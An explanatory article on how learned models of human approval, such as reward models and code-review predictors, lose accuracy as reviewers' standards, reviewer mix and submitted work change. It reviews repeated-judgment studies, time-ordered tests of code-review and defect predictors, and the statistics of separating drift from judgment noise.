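# How learned models of human approval go out of date

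## What a learned model of human approval is and how it goes out of date

A learned model of human approval, or approval model, is a statistical model that predicts whether people would accept a piece of work. It learns from verdicts people have already given on similar work. An artifact is the work being judged, such as an answer to a question, a change to a computer program, an engineering design or an idea for a research project.

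Organisations use approval models because human inspection is slow and expensive. A company whose AI systems write more code than its engineers can read may use an approval model to judge every change and send only the doubtful ones to a person. An approval model serves as a gate when its prediction determines what goes ahead or what reaches a human reviewer.

An approval model works only while old verdicts reliably predict new ones. Reviewers' standards change, new reviewers take over, and the artifacts under review change. Drift is any such change, and staleness is the resulting loss of accuracy in a model that nobody updates.

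### Drexler's proposal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) gave approval models a general role in AI development. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent pursuing its own goals. Developers would design, test and upgrade these services with the help of other AI systems. They would need some way to tell the systems what people find acceptable, and Drexler thought explicit rules and direct instruction were inadequate for this.

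Drexler proposed learning a model of human approval from existing records of human reactions. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that news, history, fiction, court records, advice columns, sitcoms and works of moral philosophy all describe people doing things and other people responding to them. An online challenge could also invite participants to trick the model with difficult cases, and its errors would become new training data.

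A developer defining a new task could use the resulting model's predictions as defaults, starting from what people are predicted to want and turning predicted disapproval into constraints on actions and side effects. Drexler distinguishes predicting whether people would approve of an event from predicting the event itself. An approval model can identify a bad plan from its intended consequences, but not from consequences that nobody foresaw.

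Drexler expects an imperfect model of approval to contain a more reliable model of concern, because it is easier to predict that people will care about a decision than to predict what they will decide. A system should therefore ask people for advice when it predicts that they will care but is unsure whether they will approve. Their answers would go back into a shared model, so that one person's correction improves every deployed copy and little human attention is needed.

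Sections 22 and 23 of the report, which contain the proposal, discuss the diversity of human preferences and the use of feedback after deployment, but not standards that change over time. A model trained on thousands of old approvals can predict approval with great confidence after people have changed their minds. Because it registers no uncertainty, the rule about asking does not trigger a request for advice. The proposed training material includes court records and fiction from many periods, and a model that ignores their dates will blend the standards of those periods.

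### Approval models in use

Programming assistants are a small, well-documented example. The assistant shows suggested code as grey text in the editor, and the programmer either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. Unwanted suggestions break concentration, so it helps to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion before showing it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, built such a predictor from about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected over six months. They trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the records and tested it on the latest 20%.

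The network's predictions matched the developers' decisions 97.3% of the time. This somewhat overstates its ability, because developers rejected roughly nine in ten suggestions during the test period (inferred from the published recall figures), and always predicting rejection would have scored about 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the network's accuracy was 92.2%. The filter that the company already had in production scored 38.4% on the same balanced set, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The filter may have been out of date, but the study did not test for this, and the filter's reliance on simple measurements, such as the number of preceding lines of code, could also explain the low score.

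The editor version was the most useful input. Removing it lowered accuracy on the balanced set by 9.6 percentage points. The researchers used it as a stand-in for the version of the code-generating model behind each suggestion, which the company would not disclose. The next most useful input was the developer's own acceptance rate over the previous seven days, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Because it covers only the past week, this input reflects changes in a developer's habits even if nobody retrains the network.

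Developers of language models use approval models on a much larger scale, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. First, a language model learns from demonstrations of good answers. People then compare several of its answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the last stage, developers adjust the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for differing too much from a reference model. The reward model is an approval model, and its scores replace human judgments in the last stage.

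A reward model can stay in use after the project that collected its human judgments has ended. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and requires no new human labels. Its developers also used reward-model scores to check progress on prompts outside the training set. Reusing a reward model this way is cheap and makes the work easy to reproduce, but it also trains the new language model to meet earlier annotators' standards, whether or not people still hold them.

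### Learning from pairwise choices

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two outputs. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are easy to average, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that annotators calibrate such scales differently. Choosing between two outputs avoids that problem but doesn't show how strong the preference is.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places among the classical models of paired comparison, alongside Thurstone's of 1927. Each artifact A has a score s(A), and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

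P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen artifact preferred to rejected artifact). A pair adds 0.31 to the sum behind this average if the model puts the chosen artifact one point ahead, and 1.31 if it puts it one point behind. Pairs that the model gets wrong by a wide margin therefore add the most.

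*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula. Preferences must be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number must capture everything that matters about an artifact, and the choice of annotator must make no difference. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. The score depends only on the artifact and the prompt, which matters for staleness because it leaves out the reviewer and the date. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) accounts for the reviewer by fitting a separate scoring function for each user, but it still leaves out the date.

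*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model a local approximation. The score stands for whatever the annotators responded to in the artifacts they happened to compare, and may mean little for other kinds of artifacts. The book also notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. So if reviewers become stricter about everything to the same degree, they still prefer A to B as often as before, and a test on pairwise choices doesn't detect the change. But a gate with a fixed passing score lets through work that they would now reject.

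### Three sources of drift

Let x stand for an artifact and r for a kind of reviewer, such as senior engineers or first-time users. The share of verdicts at time t that are approvals is

approval rate at time t = Σ over x and r of p_t(x) · p_t(r given x) · p_t(approve given x, r)

Here p_t(x) is the share of artifact x in the work submitted for judgment, p_t(r given x) is the probability that a reviewer of kind r judges it, and p_t(approve given x, r) is the probability that such a reviewer approves it. The formula follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about how people decide. An approval model learns from earlier verdicts, and any of the three factors may have changed since then.

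Artifact shift is a change in p_t(x). For example, suppose a model agrees with human reviewers on 95% of familiar artifacts and 70% of new ones. When new artifacts make up 20% of the flow, overall agreement is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. When their share reaches 60%, agreement falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, even though no reviewer has changed their mind.

Shifts on that scale can happen quickly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. On those figures, over a quarter of current code changes are work that agents added within the year. Meta's gate relies partly on a model that predicts production incidents rather than approval, so the figures show how fast artifacts can change but not how such a change affects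 an approval model.

A change in p_t(r given x) is a change in the reviewer mix. Suppose one group of reviewers approves an artifact 80% of the time and another approves it 50% of the time. If the first group makes up 75% of reviewers and the second 25%, the approval rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%. If the shares reverse, it becomes 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%. Neither group has changed its standards, but a model that learned the old rate now overestimates approval by 15 points. A gate that passes anything with a predicted approval of 70% or more would still pass this artifact.

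Norm change is a change in p_t(approve given x, r), meaning that the same kind of reviewer judges the same artifact differently at a later date. If the two groups keep their original shares of 75% and 25%, but each becomes 15 percentage points less likely to approve, the overall rate again falls from 72.5% to 57.5%. The overall rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers became stricter or the mix of reviewers changed. Telling these apart requires a record of who judged what, and preferably some artifacts that the same kinds of people judged on both dates.

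The boundaries between the factors also depend on how finely one describes artifacts and reviewers. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, developers accepted suggestions more often under older versions of the editor. The company's explanation was that editors and software libraries had changed while the code-generating model still reflected older code. Suppose a developer rejects a suggestion in autumn that she would have accepted in spring, because a library has changed. This counts as a change in the artifact if x includes the surrounding software, but as norm change if x is only the text of the suggestion. Similarly, an engineer who grows stricter with experience has either changed her norms or moved into another group of reviewers.

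The approval rate can fall without the model going out of date. If reviewers receive worse artifacts and the model correctly predicts more rejections, the approval rate drops but the model remains accurate. Reviewers may also come to like one style of answer less and another more, which can make the model wrong about both styles without changing the overall approval rate.

Learned models can also lose different amounts of accuracy over the same period. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several language models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would collect more citations, using 720,341 pairs of papers that had appeared by the end of 2024. (Citations reflect how a research community received a paper, which is related to approval but not the same thing.) A predictor built on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B was 82.7% accurate on papers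 from the training period and 83.1% accurate on papers from 2025. Another, built on the older Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 81.5% to 73.9%. The comparison does not isolate a cause, because the two test sets contained different papers and the newer base model may have been trained on more recent text.

### Drift and judgment noise

Studies of repeated judgment have found that people often disagree with themselves, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of drift. Judgment noise is variation in a person's repeated verdicts that has no lasting direction. Suppose a reviewer approves a given artifact with a probability of 80%. Drift would be a lasting change in that probability. If the probability stays at 80% and she judges the artifact twice, without the first verdict influencing the second, the two verdicts match with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Nearly a third of such repeat judgments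 would therefore differ even though her standards had not changed.

Noise also limits how accurate even a new model can be. If people approve an artifact 80% of the time, the best prediction is approval, which will be right 80% of the time. A model with 80% agreement may therefore have nothing left to learn, so it makes sense to measure staleness by how far agreement has fallen since the model was new, rather than by its distance from 100%.

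Noise and drift also need different remedies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, describes it as converting noisy preferences into a latent utility function, a single underlying score inferred from varying choices. More verdicts from the same period make the estimate of that score steadier but don't correct for drift. Pooling old verdicts with new ones can hide drift by averaging the two sets of standards.

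### The feedback loop

An approval model can itself cause drift. The code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model on users' acceptances and rejections. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing it only when p is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each version learns from users' judgments of what the previous one showed them, and users can't reveal that a suggestion was wrongly withheld if they never see it. Cursor reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes and usage stayed constant, the number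 of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which suggests that the higher rate came mainly from a change in what users saw. Users' standards may also change if they come to treat the filtered suggestions as normal. The model would then be retrained on standards it had helped to change. Whether this process stabilises depends on how strongly people respond to what they see, which researchers have studied mathematically.

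## Repeated-judgment studies: whether the same people give the same verdict later

The most direct way to look for norm change is to show the same person the same artifact twice. A different verdict must then come from norm change or from judgment noise.

Telling those two apart usually takes more than two occasions. Suppose noise adds variance σ² to each of a person's ratings, and the person's standards also wander at random, adding variance δ² each week. The expected squared difference between two ratings k weeks apart is then

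2σ² + kδ²

With noise alone (δ = 0), the difference is as large after a day as after a year, but drift makes it grow with the interval. A study with only two occasions can still detect drift if a whole group moves in the same direction, because the noise largely cancels in the group's average. If some people become stricter and others more lenient, the drift doesn't show in the average. Two studies from November 2025, both led from Duke University, took these two approaches.

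### Research ideas rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers in six Duke departments to rate research ideas in their own fields. Each participant rated seven ideas in a first survey and seven in a second, a median of 23 days later. In each survey, six ideas came from an AI system and one was a summary of a recent paper by somebody else. The summary was an anchor item, which is an item people judge again, unchanged, to show whether their standards have moved. Participants did not know that it would appear in both surveys. They scored every idea on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and ease of implementation, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10.

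The second survey also tested an approval model. The AI system had generated 100 ideas for each participant, and an evaluator based on a language model picked the six to show. For the first survey, the evaluator combined its scores on the eight criteria using weights the researchers had set by hand. Zhang and colleagues then refitted it to the human ratings from that survey. They adjusted its score on each criterion to match human scores, and used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the overall rating from the adjusted scores. For the second survey, the refitted evaluator picked six ideas from the same 100.

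The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The interval includes zero, so the rise may be due to chance. With different rules for removing outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, and it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the eight versions of the analysis. Even if the rise is real, it can't be part of a steady trend, because 0.44 points every 23 days would add up to seven points in a year on a ten-point scale.

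Individual ratings changed much more than the average did. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings persists from one occasion to the next, was 0.586 (interval 0.348 to 0.759), where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. Roughly 41% of the variation came from participants differing from their own earlier ratings. Based on the published figures, a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with 95% confidence that their opinion had changed.

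The researchers also estimated the weight of each criterion in the overall rating, and found no significant change between the surveys. The weights may still have changed, because the smallest p-value, after adjustment for testing eight criteria, was 0.071, and a study of this size could miss a modest change. If ratings did rise while the weights stayed the same, an approval model would rank ideas as well as before, but a gate with a fixed passing score would become too strict.

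### Whether the gain disappeared

The AI-generated ideas in the second survey scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. Zhang and colleagues suspected that participants had become more generous, so they subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea from that participant's change on the AI ideas. The average gain became −0.156, with an interval from −0.766 to 0.454. They concluded that the apparent gain disappeared once they accounted for drift.

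The corrected interval includes both zero and 0.29, the full original gain, so the refitted evaluator may have chosen better ideas, equally good ones or worse ones.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the correction, which relies on one noisy item per person. The standard deviation across participants was about 2.2 points for the change on the repeated idea and about 2.4 for the corrected gain (both calculated from the published effect sizes). With that much variation, a study would need roughly 550 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.29.

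The correction also assumes that ratings of AI ideas drift as much as ratings of the human-written one. Other figures in the study cast doubt on this. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both surveys, since the old and new evaluators often agreed. When the researchers left these out, the uncorrected gain rose from 0.29 to 0.57. If r is the average change on the AI ideas that people rated twice, then

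0.29 ≈ (2.78 / 6) × r + (3.22 / 6) × 0.57

which gives r ≈ −0.03. This is a rough estimate, because the overlap varied between participants, but it suggests that ratings of the repeated AI ideas hardly moved. A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both surveys, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points (interval −0.24 to 0.51). Subtracting 0.13 from 0.57 would leave most of the gain in place. That interval also includes 0.44, however, so the smaller group doesn't contradict the main result either.

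The mix of reviewers also complicates the result. The evaluator learned from the first-round ratings of 41 faculty members, only 21 of whom completed the second survey. The other 42 participants in the final sample were postdoctoral fellows, students and research staff, so two-thirds of the people judging the evaluator's choices had played no part in training it. A smaller gain than expected could reflect a difference between faculty and other researchers, even if nobody's standards had changed.

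Zhang and colleagues propose a better test. A second survey could mix ideas chosen by the refitted evaluator with ideas chosen by an unadjusted one and ideas that the refitted evaluator ranks low. The same people would rate all of them at the same time, so if they had become more generous overall, ratings would rise in every set and the comparison between sets would not be affected.

There was good reason to expect the refitting to help. The original evaluator gave a quarter of its weight to how far an idea broke with established ways of working, but this criterion had almost no relation to the participants' overall ratings after controlling for the other seven. The evaluator gave 5% to clarity, which was among the strongest predictors of those ratings.

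### Kidney allocation over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, questioned people more times but over a shorter period. They showed members of the public pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants could attend up to five sessions, about two days apart, and attending all five took a little over eight days. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

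The main analysis covers 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers measured instability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose less often. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher where the choice involved more trade-offs.

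*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs of patients that divided opinion, and 1% of the time or less on three pairs where nearly everybody agreed. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the unusual answers took longer (a median of 8 seconds, against 6 for the usual ones). Participants also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. A gate that sends only doubtful cases to people will therefore get its new training data from the cases where human verdicts are least repeatable.

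To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, then measured how often two models made the same prediction, correcting for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less. The correlation between agreement and the time gap was statistically significant but weak, at −0.12. Squaring it shows that the time gap accounts for just over 1% of the variation in agreement (measured in ranks).

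Models fitted to different sessions would disagree even if people never changed, because 60 choices are too few to determine exactly how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating participants who applied a fixed rule with perfect consistency. The simulated participants' session models agreed on about 88% of predictions, compared with about 80% for real participants. Fitting error could therefore account for over half of the disagreement between real participants' models. The rest need not be norm change either, because the simulation left out judgment noise, which makes session models differ even when a person's priorities stay the same.

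The correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the gap between sessions is the study's best evidence of drift, because a constant amount of fitting error and noise can't explain why agreement falls as the gap grows. But the correlation could also arise because people decide differently in their first session, while they are still learning the task. The longest gaps all begin with an early session, so agreement would then fall as the gap grows even if nobody changed after the first day or two.

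The repeated pairs could be used to check for noise, but the published instability score pools repetitions within a session with those between sessions. Each pair appeared twice within a session, which took about 22 minutes on average, and again days later. If people contradicted themselves as often within a session as between sessions, noise would be enough to explain the contradictions. If they did so more often between sessions, the excess would reflect change over days.

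### Prediction errors among unstable participants

Keswani and colleagues then asked whether unstable people are harder to predict. They divided participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers to repeated pairs and the agreement between their session models. This gave 147 people stable on both measures, 153 unstable on both, and 104 stable on one. They then trained a neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model to predict each participant's choices. These networks' error rates were 16 percentage points higher on average for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. A single GPT-2 language model, fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices, had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors in every group.

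Most of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They measured instability over the same sessions that supplied the test data, and people who often contradict themselves are bound to be hard to predict. A large gap would appear even if everybody's standards were fixed and some people just applied them less consistently than others.

A second analysis bears more directly on staleness. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For models trained on the first session, their regression gives approximately these error rates after n further choices (taking the logarithm as natural):

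stable on both measures: 0.139 + 0.006 × ln(n)

unstable on both measures: 0.243 + 0.012 × ln(n)

At the first new choice, the predicted error rates are 14% and 24%. After 240 choices, or four more sessions, they are 17% and 31%. The gap grows from about 10 percentage points to about 14, so roughly three-quarters of the final gap was there from the start. In the unstable group, error rose with distance from training for models trained on each of the first four sessions. The increase was significant for three of those sessions and just short of significant for the fourth.

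This rise is also partly an artifact of the method. If a participant's later choices depart from the pattern of the first session, the session models differ, and the participant is more likely to be put in the unstable group. The same departure makes a model trained on the first session do worse on the later choices. Grouping the people who changed most can show that some people changed, but it exaggerates how much a typical person did. The stable group is more informative, because the selection works against finding a rise there. Its error rate rose by about 3 points over the same 240 choices, although there was no significant rise in this group with a second type of neural network trained on the first session. A fairer test would use some sessions to classify people and others to measure the errors.

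Dropout complicates all of these comparisons. Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four, and only 132 all five. Errors close to the training session therefore come from all 404, while errors at the greatest distance come largely from the 132 who finished. The rise in error would look smaller than it is for most people if those who stayed were more conscientious, and larger if they had become bored but wanted the payment. Following only those 132 people from start to finish would remove this problem, but the sample would be smaller and less typical.

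Attendance may also have affected who counted as unstable. The published measure of model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions instead of averaging it. Someone who attended five sessions therefore has four terms in the sum, compared with two for someone who attended three. By this definition, people who left early tend to score lower, so the unstable group may contain too many of them.

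### The accuracy ceiling set by noise

An approval model that had learned every participant's usual answers would still be wrong on 6% to 20% of the answers to the repeated kidney pairs, because participants departed from their usual answers that often. A model could do better only if it had information about the particular occasion, such as the person's mood.

The true ceiling for those pairs is probably a little below the 80% to 94% that these figures imply. The figures compare each person's responses with their usual answer, which was itself calculated from those responses, and a short record makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would match their own more frequent answer about 62% of the time on average, although nobody could predict their next answer with more than 50% accuracy.

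The accuracy of predicting numerical ratings has a similar ceiling. With an intraclass correlation of 0.586, a model that perfectly predicted each Duke researcher's lasting opinion of an idea would explain about 59% of the variation in single ratings. Its predictions would correlate with those ratings at √0.586 ≈ 0.77 and would typically miss by about 1.6 points.

The ceiling depends heavily on the task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who rated how similar two AI responses were, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which many phrases recur. When the same phrase came up again weeks or months later, the expert gave it the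 same part of speech 99.3% of the time. The expert was probably less consistent on the rest of the text, since stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently. To know the ceiling for its own approval model, an organisation has to measure it on its own kind of artifact.

A few repeated verdicts remove most of the noise. If a reviewer accepts a certain kind of design 80% of the time, a single verdict differs from her usual answer 20% of the time. The majority of three independent verdicts differs from it about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 2%.

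Now suppose her standards change, and her chance of accepting the design falls from 80% to 30% halfway through a long series of verdicts. The average over the whole series is 55%, so a model fitted to all of it predicts acceptance, although she now rejects seven designs in ten. The model needs new verdicts in place of old ones, but replacing them too quickly makes it follow noise. If her standards hadn't changed and the model relied only on her latest verdict, it would wrongly predict rejection one time in five. Discounting old verdicts gradually is a compromise, and the right rate depends on how fast standards are changing.

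### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Perhaps an approval model should not follow every lasting change in a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should adapt to legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection or experience, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or cognitive bias.

In their own data, participants who gave consistent answers tended to simplify their decisions over time, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, which would make the later ones better. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a method that uses only choices cannot tell them apart, even though the old model should be kept in the first case and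 replaced in the second.

Dates help somewhat, because tiredness should wear off between sessions, while a considered change of view should last. But they only help separate temporary changes from lasting ones, and an arbitrary change can also last. Someone who adopts a shortcut out of boredom may keep using it permanently.

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, but their study suggests that the reasons people give can be inaccurate. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the features that best explained the participants' choices. The match was worst among people who gave the most consistent answers. The researchers think these people relied on very few features but reported that more mattered.

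Some inconsistent verdicts may not reflect a change of mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday while following the same principle. A model that recorded this as indifference would be more accurate than one that tried to predict the next choice. They add that the patients would not be indifferent to the outcome, so a system that advises on such cases should detect when its users have no settled preference.

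An experiment with text annotators comes closer to showing a legitimate change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labelling about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The total number of labels barely changed, but on average people repeated only 65% of the original labels for a technique.

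In interviews, annotators explained some of these changes by saying they had come to read irony as manipulation, or to see hidden intent in remarks that had seemed neutral. One called this a deeper analysis rather than a revision. They noticed other changes but could not fully explain them.

The later labels were also slightly more useful for training. When the researchers gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and tested it on the dialogues from the middle period, the average overlap between predicted and human labels was 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotators had become more competent. But the same people had also produced the test labels, after a session in which the researchers answered questions about the task. The later labels may have matched the test labels better because the annotators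 had settled into the same habits, whether or not those habits were an improvement. On either reading, the earlier labels were a slightly worse guide to the annotators' later judgments, which is what staleness would produce.

### Longer intervals

The studies of ideas, kidneys and social influence lasted from about a week to just over a month. An approval model may stay in use for years, but there is little evidence on how the same people judge the same things over periods that long.

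*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) covers a longer interval but only one person. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. The expert did not repeat the work after a day or two, when the labels might have varied just as much, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the passage of time.

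The Latin grammar labels stayed almost the same over weeks or months, so a long gap doesn't by itself make judgments unreliable. Judgments that require interpretation seem more likely to change than those that apply clear rules, and approval usually requires interpretation. Markiewicz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Abercrombie and others in which annotators labelling hate speech agreed with themselves less as time went on. Drift would cause this decline and constant noise would not, but labelling hate speech is a different task from approving work.

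A convincing study of approval would ask the same people to judge the same artifacts again after a day, a month and a year. Disagreement after a day would measure noise, and any additional disagreement after a year would measure drift. Such a study is hard to run. Nine in ten participants in the kidney study failed to complete five valid sessions in little more than a week, and people who remember an artifact may repeat their old verdict out of habit.

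## Comparisons across years and across groups of reviewers

Repeated-judgment studies last days or months, but software projects and moderation services have years of records. Researchers can train a model on the early records and test it on the later ones. They can also ask different groups of people to judge the same items, which shows how much a change of reviewers might matter. Both approaches cover more time or more people than asking the same reviewers again, but they make it harder to tell what caused a difference.

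### Predicting which code changes reviewers accept

Projects that use the code-review tool Gerrit have a record of every proposed change and whether it was merged into the software or abandoned. In *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews*, Islam, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) used 146,612 changes from three open-source projects, from 2012 to 2018, to build PredCR, an approval model that predicts a change's outcome when a developer submits it. About 88% of the changes were merged.

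The researchers sorted each project's changes by date and divided them into 11 windows of equal size. They trained PredCR on window 1 and tested it on window 2, then trained on windows 1 and 2 and tested on window 3, and so on. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen merged change above a randomly chosen abandoned one. Guessing gives 50%. PredCR averaged 84% to 86%, depending on the project, and did better in the last five tests (86% to 90%) than in the first five (81% to 83%).

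Acceptance therefore remained predictable for years when the model received new data before every test. The study did not test a model left unchanged, so it does not show how stale one would become. Some of PredCR's inputs also track recent activity, such as the share of a project's changes merged in the previous 60 days. The seven-day acceptance rate did the same in the study of code suggestions.

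Time-ordered tests are easy to get wrong. Islam and colleagues found an error in the published code for an earlier predictor. The code calculated each author's past success rate from all the changes the author had submitted earlier, but some of those were still under review when the new change was submitted, so the rate included verdicts that had not yet been given. To avoid this, a test has to use the date of each verdict as well as the date of each submission.

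Information about the reviewers was the most useful input: the number of human and automated reviewers, how long the human reviewers had been registered, and how many reviews they had recently taken part in. Without it, AUC fell by 11 to 16 points. Removing every measurement of the code, such as lines added, lowered it by less than one point. A change of reviewers could therefore greatly affect a model like this one. But projects don't assign reviewers at random, and experienced reviewers may receive different kinds of code changes, so these figures don't show that another reviewer would have reached a different verdict.

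### Defect predictors left unchanged

The best-known test of models left unchanged after training is McIntosh and Kamei's *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (2018), which studied models that predict which code changes will introduce a bug. They trained models on three- or six-month periods of data from two fast-moving projects, Qt and OpenStack, and tested each model on later periods, using 37,524 changes in total. A year after training, the models were considerably worse at picking out faulty changes, and their predicted probabilities were less accurate. McIntosh and Kamei recommended retraining on data from the last three months.

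A defect is not the same as disapproval, because reviewers approve code that later fails and reject working code that is hard to read or unnecessary. Whether a code change contains a bug doesn't depend on the reviewers' standards, so a shift in those standards is not an obvious explanation for the decline. So a model can go out of date when only the software and its developers change. An approval model for code is subject to the same changes, plus any shift in reviewers' standards.

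Defect records still depend on human judgment about what counts as a bug. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, checked the 1,880 bug reports behind the OpenStack data by hand. They found that 29% did not describe bugs at all, and another 11% described bugs caused by something outside the code's own history, such as a new requirement or a fault in an external library, rather than by an earlier code change. They removed the bugs with outside causes and repeated the tests. For models trained on a single period, the loss of AUC after a year was 8 to 19 points, compared with 3 to 34 in the original study. Errors in the labels had made the effect of age look more erratic than it was.

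Even the corrected figures overstate how stale the models become, because they measure the drop from each model's score on its own training period. Models usually do best on the data they learned from, even if nothing changes afterwards. Five of the three-month models could be tested a year later. Their scores had fallen by an average of about 10 points by the next quarter and about 14 points after a year (calculated from the published scores), so most of the drop came before the models had much time to age.

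Testing an old model and a new one on the same quarter is fairer, since both are then scored on the same artifacts. In the last three quarters of the OpenStack data, a model trained on the previous quarter scored only 2 points higher than one trained a year before the test. In the two quarters before those, the gap was 6 and 11 points. The gap was wider for still older models. In the final quarter, a model trained two years earlier scored 64%, while the newest scored 74%. This comparison also shows which quarters were difficult for models of every age. In the second-to-last quarter, none scored above 68%.

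Other projects showed no such decline. Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, first reproduced McIntosh and Kamei's result on the original data. They then tested about 218,000 changes from four other projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL, with records from 1996 to 2010. Older models did about as well as newer ones, both with random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) and with logistic regression, a statistical method closer to the one McIntosh and Kamei used. The most likely explanation is that these four projects were changing more slowly than Qt and OpenStack.

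The best training data also differed between projects. In the four slower projects, models trained on the whole history scored 1 to 2 points of AUC higher than models trained on the latest six months. On the Qt and OpenStack data, recent records worked better. A retraining interval that suits one project may therefore discard useful data in another. Jahanshahi and colleagues also found that the importance of inputs such as the size of a change and the developer's experience fluctuated in the slower projects even though accuracy held up, so drift can occur without making a model noticeably stale.

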